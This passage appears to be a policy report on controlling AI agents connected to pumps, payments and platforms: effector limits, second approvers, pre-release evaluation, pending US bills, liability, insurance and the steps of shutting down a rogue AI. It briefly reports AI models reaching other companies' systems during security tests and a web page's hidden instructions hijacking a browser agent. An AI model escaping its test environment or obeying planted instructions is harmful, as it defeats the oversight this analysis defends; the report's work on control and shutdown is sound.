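| Liability with insurance | Lawmakers; insurers set the terms | No, unless the law requires cover | Yes, since harm counts however it happened | Usually only after an accident | Depends on the risk |

The company or user can switch off most of the cheapest designs without anyone else's agreement. Limits at the effector, the system that carries out the AI's action, offer the most protection for their cost of any design in the table, but only when somebody else owns the effector or controls the limit. A bank loses almost nothing by refusing an agent's transfer, but a waterworks that caps its own pump speeds gives up some savings every day, and the managers who set the cap can raise it. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 dealt with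 this problem by giving control of the checks to brokers rather than their trading customers.

Outside checks matter because a company can miss a breach for months. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other companies' systems during security tests. A vendor had given the models internet access they should not have had. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models that summer. The vendor apparently made an ordinary mistake, and one that wanted to hide such a connection could presumably have done so for longer.

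### What a second approver adds

A manager who grants one in 20 requests for an exception has about a 16% chance of getting through three years of monthly requests without granting any. If each request also needs the consent of a second party who independently grants 5%, both approve only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of requests, and the chance of three years without an exception rises to 0.9975^36, or about 91%. A single approver would have to refuse 399 out of 400 requests to do as well.

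This gain shrinks if both approvers face the same commercial pressure. Suppose little is at stake in nine months out of ten, and each approver grants 1% of requests in those months. In the tenth month a large contract depends on the answer, and each grants 41%. Each approver still grants 5% on average, but both now approve the same request about 1.7% of the time, nearly always in the contract months. The chance of three years without an exception falls to 54%. If the second approver always copied the first, it would fall back to 16%.

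An approver who sees a colleague's signature may copy the decision unintentionally, assuming that the colleague has checked the details. If the second approver grants half of the requests that arrive already signed, the chance is 40%. Sending the request to both at once, with neither seeing the other's answer, removes this problem and requires no extra resources.

A second approver with different incentives is hard to find. The vendor's safety department is a poor choice because it also loses the sale if it refuses. An insurer that would pay for an accident, or a neighboring utility that shares the reservoir, is a better choice. Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests. If each approver independently grants 80% of the requests that deserve approval, only 64% of them get both approvals.

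### When the evaluator misses the deadline

An independent regulator can still let everything through if it is slow. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

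Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the blueprint clause by clause. Khan objects that under this clause the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects CAISI to lack expert staff, who can earn more at AI companies, rather than computing power.

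The default matters a lot when an evaluator falls behind. Suppose the law lets developers release a model if the evaluator hasn't finished within 60 days. If its team finishes one model every 30 days and five developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes two in time and the other three developers release theirs unevaluated. This can happen without collusion, because developers already hurry to match each other's releases.

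Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A single 60-day extension would let the team finish four of the five models, but if permission then became automatic, the fifth would still go out untested. The review period should also start only once the developer's file is complete. If it starts when the developer applies, a developer that hands over its documents slowly uses up the evaluator's time.

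Default permission is sometimes reasonable. Companies planning a large merger in the US must usually wait 30 days before going ahead, but regulators can extend the wait by demanding more information, and they can sue to break up the merged company later. Regulators have no such remedy for a model whose weights anyone can download. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design has the legitimate purpose of avoiding a single government censor between a company and its product, but the design also removes the system's only hard stop. Khan adds that disclosure and liability are workable for most harms but cannot undo a catastrophe.

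The blueprint also calls for annual audits by outside firms, which the developers would hire and pay. Khan recommends rotating the auditors or having someone other than the developers choose them, and asks why the government shouldn't do the audits itself when there are only about five frontier developers. Few qualified auditors exist yet. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

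### The bills before Congress

Three pending bills would go further than OpenAI's blueprint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Their financial incentives would be better than a hired auditor's, because their salaries wouldn't depend on the company. But evaluators who work at a company for years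 can still become sympathetic to its staff. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors may stay at the same US nuclear plant.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a waterworks connects an agent that bursts a main and floods the neighbors, the model's developer would pay, provided that counts as an unintended action. This would give developers a financial reason to find out what their customers connect to their models, which they mostly lack today. But the waterworks' own share of the loss might not rise, in which case it would be as keen to connect the agent as before unless the developer raised its price or refused. Developers could also write contracts that require the waterworks to reimburse them. Much would depend on how the final text defines "unintended", since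 the waterworks did intend the agent to choose pump speeds.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A delay is also easy to repeat, as the EU showed when it postponed its high-risk rules.

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's framework for frontier models is "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August but did not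 publish it. Outsiders can't tell when officials waive a condition that was never made public, so a public statute would be an improvement even if it set the same conditions.

The MONITOR Act and Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations for testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, had a Commerce Department official license and oversee these organizations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That official could revoke a lenient tester's license, but the tester may still want to keep its customers happy between inspections.

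All three bills mainly concern models, but a separation rule has to cover what those models are connected to. Approval before release can't settle whether a model will summarize meeting notes or run a chlorine pump, because the customer decides that later. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a separation rule, since CAISI could require developers to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a way to limit automated AI research, not the automation of waterworks.

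Incident reports under the July FRONTIER text would also have missed most failures of separation. The definition of "critical safety incident" published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception. A single burst main would probably not qualify. The text also exempts harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute". An agent can reach a pump only through other software, so after an accident the developer and the connector's maker would each have a reason to blame the other.

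Companies also try to shape these rules before anyone votes on them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. According to Khan, Anthropic had proposed a testing regime in June that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. It therefore matters who drafts a rule as well as who can lift it.

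### Making somebody pay

Other bills rely on legal liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Hawley-Murphy bill would reach the company that chose to connect the agent, but it would not cover an agent that controls a pump and does damage through its own authorized login, because that isn't hacking.

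The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from updates they control, and they can't use contract terms to avoid liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer.

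These provisions close several routes around the law. Free and open-source software, including AI models, is exempt if supplied outside commercial activity, but a vendor that builds an open model into a pump controller and sells the controller is liable for that product. A company that substantially modifies a product becomes liable as if it were the manufacturer.

The directive has a large gap for infrastructure, because only individuals can claim and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for business. If a defective agent bursts a water main, a family with a flooded basement can claim from the agent's manufacturer. Under the directive, the shopkeepers next door can't claim for their stock, and the waterworks can't claim for its pipes. They would have to rely on contracts or on national laws, which often require proof of fault. The manufacturer's expected cost could therefore be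 far below the total damage.

Insurance could fill part of this gap, but some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation.

When insurers exclude AI agents from their policies, the effect depends on whether the law requires insurance. If a waterworks must insure an AI agent before connecting it and no insurer will cover it, the agent stays disconnected, and the insurers keeping it disconnected have their own money at stake. Without such a requirement, the waterworks can connect the agent uninsured, and an accident large enough to bankrupt it would leave the victims with little compensation.

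Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance. US law requires the owner of each large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Since each owner might have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. The law also caps what owners pay, which leaves the worst losses with the public. Water companies could pool the risk of AI agents in a similar way, though there are only dozens of nuclear plants and they are much easier to inspect.

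### Watching public tool registries

Governments can learn something about new connections without a new law. Stein's study at the UK AI Security Institute counted public MCP servers that could make payments, and an agency could repeat the count every month. It could also monitor individual servers. At half an hour each, one person could check all 370 relocated servers in Kraishan's data in about five weeks.

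The official registry would be more useful if it required publishers to list the tools in each version. A monitor could then flag a weather server that had gained a payment tool.

Monitoring is inexpensive and gives good visibility, at least for public tools, but it can't block anything. It also depends on developers continuing to publish their tools. If a listing brought inspections, a vendor could give its connector to customers privately, so an agency that used the registry to punish people would soon have less to monitor. The agency would probably do better to use the data as a warning of where rules are falling behind, and to enforce the rules at the bank or the plant.

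### A gatekeeper with its own agent

Platforms can enforce rules that governments haven't written. Amazon is trying to do so by suing Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping agent. Amazon alleges that Perplexity ignored demands to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Comet probably entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge.

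If Amazon's position prevails, a customer's consent will not be enough to give an agent access, and platforms will have legal grounds to act against agents that use a person's login. That would address one of the hardest cases, since a platform controls its own checkout and can refuse a browser as well as a connector. The platform also has reason to be cautious, because in 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of Comet.

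But Amazon's interest in keeping out other companies' agents only partly overlaps with protecting customers from agents in general. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a feature called Buy for Me that makes purchases on other retailers' websites. In early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through Buy for Me without asking. Amazon also earns a great deal from showing human shoppers advertisements that an agent might skip.

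A gatekeeper like this may be quite reliable at blocking rivals' agents, because doing so is profitable, but it is unreliable at restricting its own. It might also admit a rival's agent for a fee without any new evidence that the agent is safe. Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring platforms to publish their conditions for agents, apply the same conditions to their own, and let an outside body hear appeals. A bank has less of a conflict as long as it doesn't sell a shopping agent, though banks and card networks may well start to.

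### Why disconnecting late is a weak substitute

The AI Kill Switch Act follows the logic that strict rules about connecting an agent might seem unnecessary if companies can always disconnect it after something goes wrong. Developers would need ways to slow, suspend and shut down their systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

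*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines how a shutdown would work in practice. It describes six escalating steps. First, somebody notices the problem. Then the developer or cloud provider disconnects the agent or revokes its credentials, and if that fails, the developer shuts down the model. The last three steps are shutting down the data center, cutting its network links and finally cutting its electricity.

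Each step can fail for a mundane reason. The agent may hold logins that nobody has recorded. The developer may not control the computers a customer runs the model on. A data center operator may refuse, and a court order takes time. Cutting every network link means reaching many private companies, and one missed link defeats the attempt. Backup generators can keep a data center running without the grid, as they did in two recent events. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut an AI system's power today, and that current proposals deal with who should decide instead of how to carry out the decision.

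The first five steps are unlikely to fail independently. Colgan and colleagues list commercial or legal concerns among the reasons a developer may be unwilling to act, and those concerns affect several steps at once. A vendor that fears losing a contract has a reason to doubt the first alarm, delay revoking its credentials and fight a court order. The same pressures led to the agent being connected in the first place. If each step failed one time in five and the failures were independent, all five would fail together in about one case in 3,000. Because the steps share these pressures, the actual rate is probably higher.

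Disconnection is also slow compared with the damage. Knight Capital's trading disaster was over in about 45 minutes, and no court would have issued an order by then. One person can refuse a credential beforehand, but withdrawing access later means finding every login and every copy of the agent. Some of these difficulties are specific to the paper's scenario, in which a company runs a modified model on rented computers. A waterworks can unplug its own connector, but it then needs people who can run the pumps by hand.

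### One request, four designs

Suppose a pump manufacturer offers to cut a city utility's maintenance bill by $150,000 a year if the utility lets the manufacturer's AI agent write new settings directly to its pump controls.

The agent runs on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's usage policy requires human review of high-stakes actions. The manufacturer adds a contract clause saying that a technician oversees the agent. OpenAI never learns of the request for write access, because its policy doesn't require anyone to report it. The agent has write access within a week, and whether the utility is in breach depends on how closely a technician in another city monitors the agent.

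An engineer at a utility can give an AI agent a login that only allows it to change the speed of six pumps and that expires after 30 days. The control system will refuse any other command, even if the agent writes its own program to send it. When the login expires, the agent stops working and the manufacturer complains. Renewing the login takes the engineer ten minutes every month, while creating one that lasts five years takes ten minutes once. Because the engineer saves time by choosing the longer login, the utility should require a second signature for any login that lasts more than 30 days.

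The utility can grant the manufacturer write access at less risk by placing a limit at the effector, in this case each pump's own controller. The controller accepts only speeds between 900 and 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and changes of at most 50 rpm an hour, and nobody can alter those limits without a key at the pump. The utility still gets most of its discount, though the agent can choose a poor speed within the range. When the manufacturer later asks for 1,700 rpm in a dry summer, the managers only have to decide whether to allow that speed, which they can test on one pump.

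Under licensing with inspection, the utility must apply to a regulator, which asks for results from a spare pump and sends an inspector. If this takes four months, the utility loses $50,000 of the discount. The inspector may also notice a cellular modem that the manufacturer fitted "for diagnostics", which none of the other designs would reveal. This gives the manufacturer a reason to lobby for an exemption for maintenance tools, and it will have many allies because every other equipment maker wants the same exemption.

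For pump speeds, the limit in the controller seems to offer the best protection for the money, with a short-lived credential in front of it. Licensing makes more sense where a bad setting within the permitted range could hurt people, as with chlorine dosing, or where the operator has a record of quietly raising its own limits.

### Objections

Strict designs are hardest to afford for the operators with the least money. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. If every system applied for one connection and an inspector spent two weeks on each application, the reviews would take about 2,000 inspector-years. That workload rules out licensing every connection separately. A regulator could instead approve a standard package once, such as a connector plus fixed limits in the pump's controller, and then visit 2% of the plants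 that install it. At two days a visit, that would take about nine inspector-years.

Gatekeepers also gain power over everyone who needs their approval. Khan warns that audits and evaluations can become a costly barrier for startups trying to reach the frontier, which benefits the companies already there. A government gatekeeper could be worse, since it might punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The US government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its contract terms, and its threat would have been much stronger if it could also have withheld a license. Courts and published criteria help somewhat. Distributing enforcement helps more, because no single gatekeeper has control when thousands of plants each enforce limits on their own pumps.

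Another worry is that rules will drive AI abroad or towards models that anyone can download. This is a strong objection to rules about models. Khan notes that incident reporting, for example, breaks down once a model's weights are public. Rules about effectors hold up much better, at least for machinery. A pump in Ohio stays there, and its controller enforces the same maximum speed whether the command comes from an American model, a Chinese model or a person. Effector limits protect payments less well, because a trading firm can move to a country with looser rules and a cryptocurrency wallet has no location.

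The most troubling objection is that a design no one can circumvent also blocks people who have good reasons to bypass it. Suppose a model finds a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in a pump controller. The manufacturer wants its agent to install a fix tonight, but two approvers and an inspector might take a week to sign off.

A utility could prepare for this by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as disconnecting the office network or installing a fix signed by the manufacturer. Access would end automatically after 24 hours, and the utility would have to report each use to its regulator. Emergency access also encourages integration creep, because using it is faster than asking for permission. The number of uses would give some warning, since a vendor that declares 40 emergencies a year, rather than two, is using emergency access to avoid asking.
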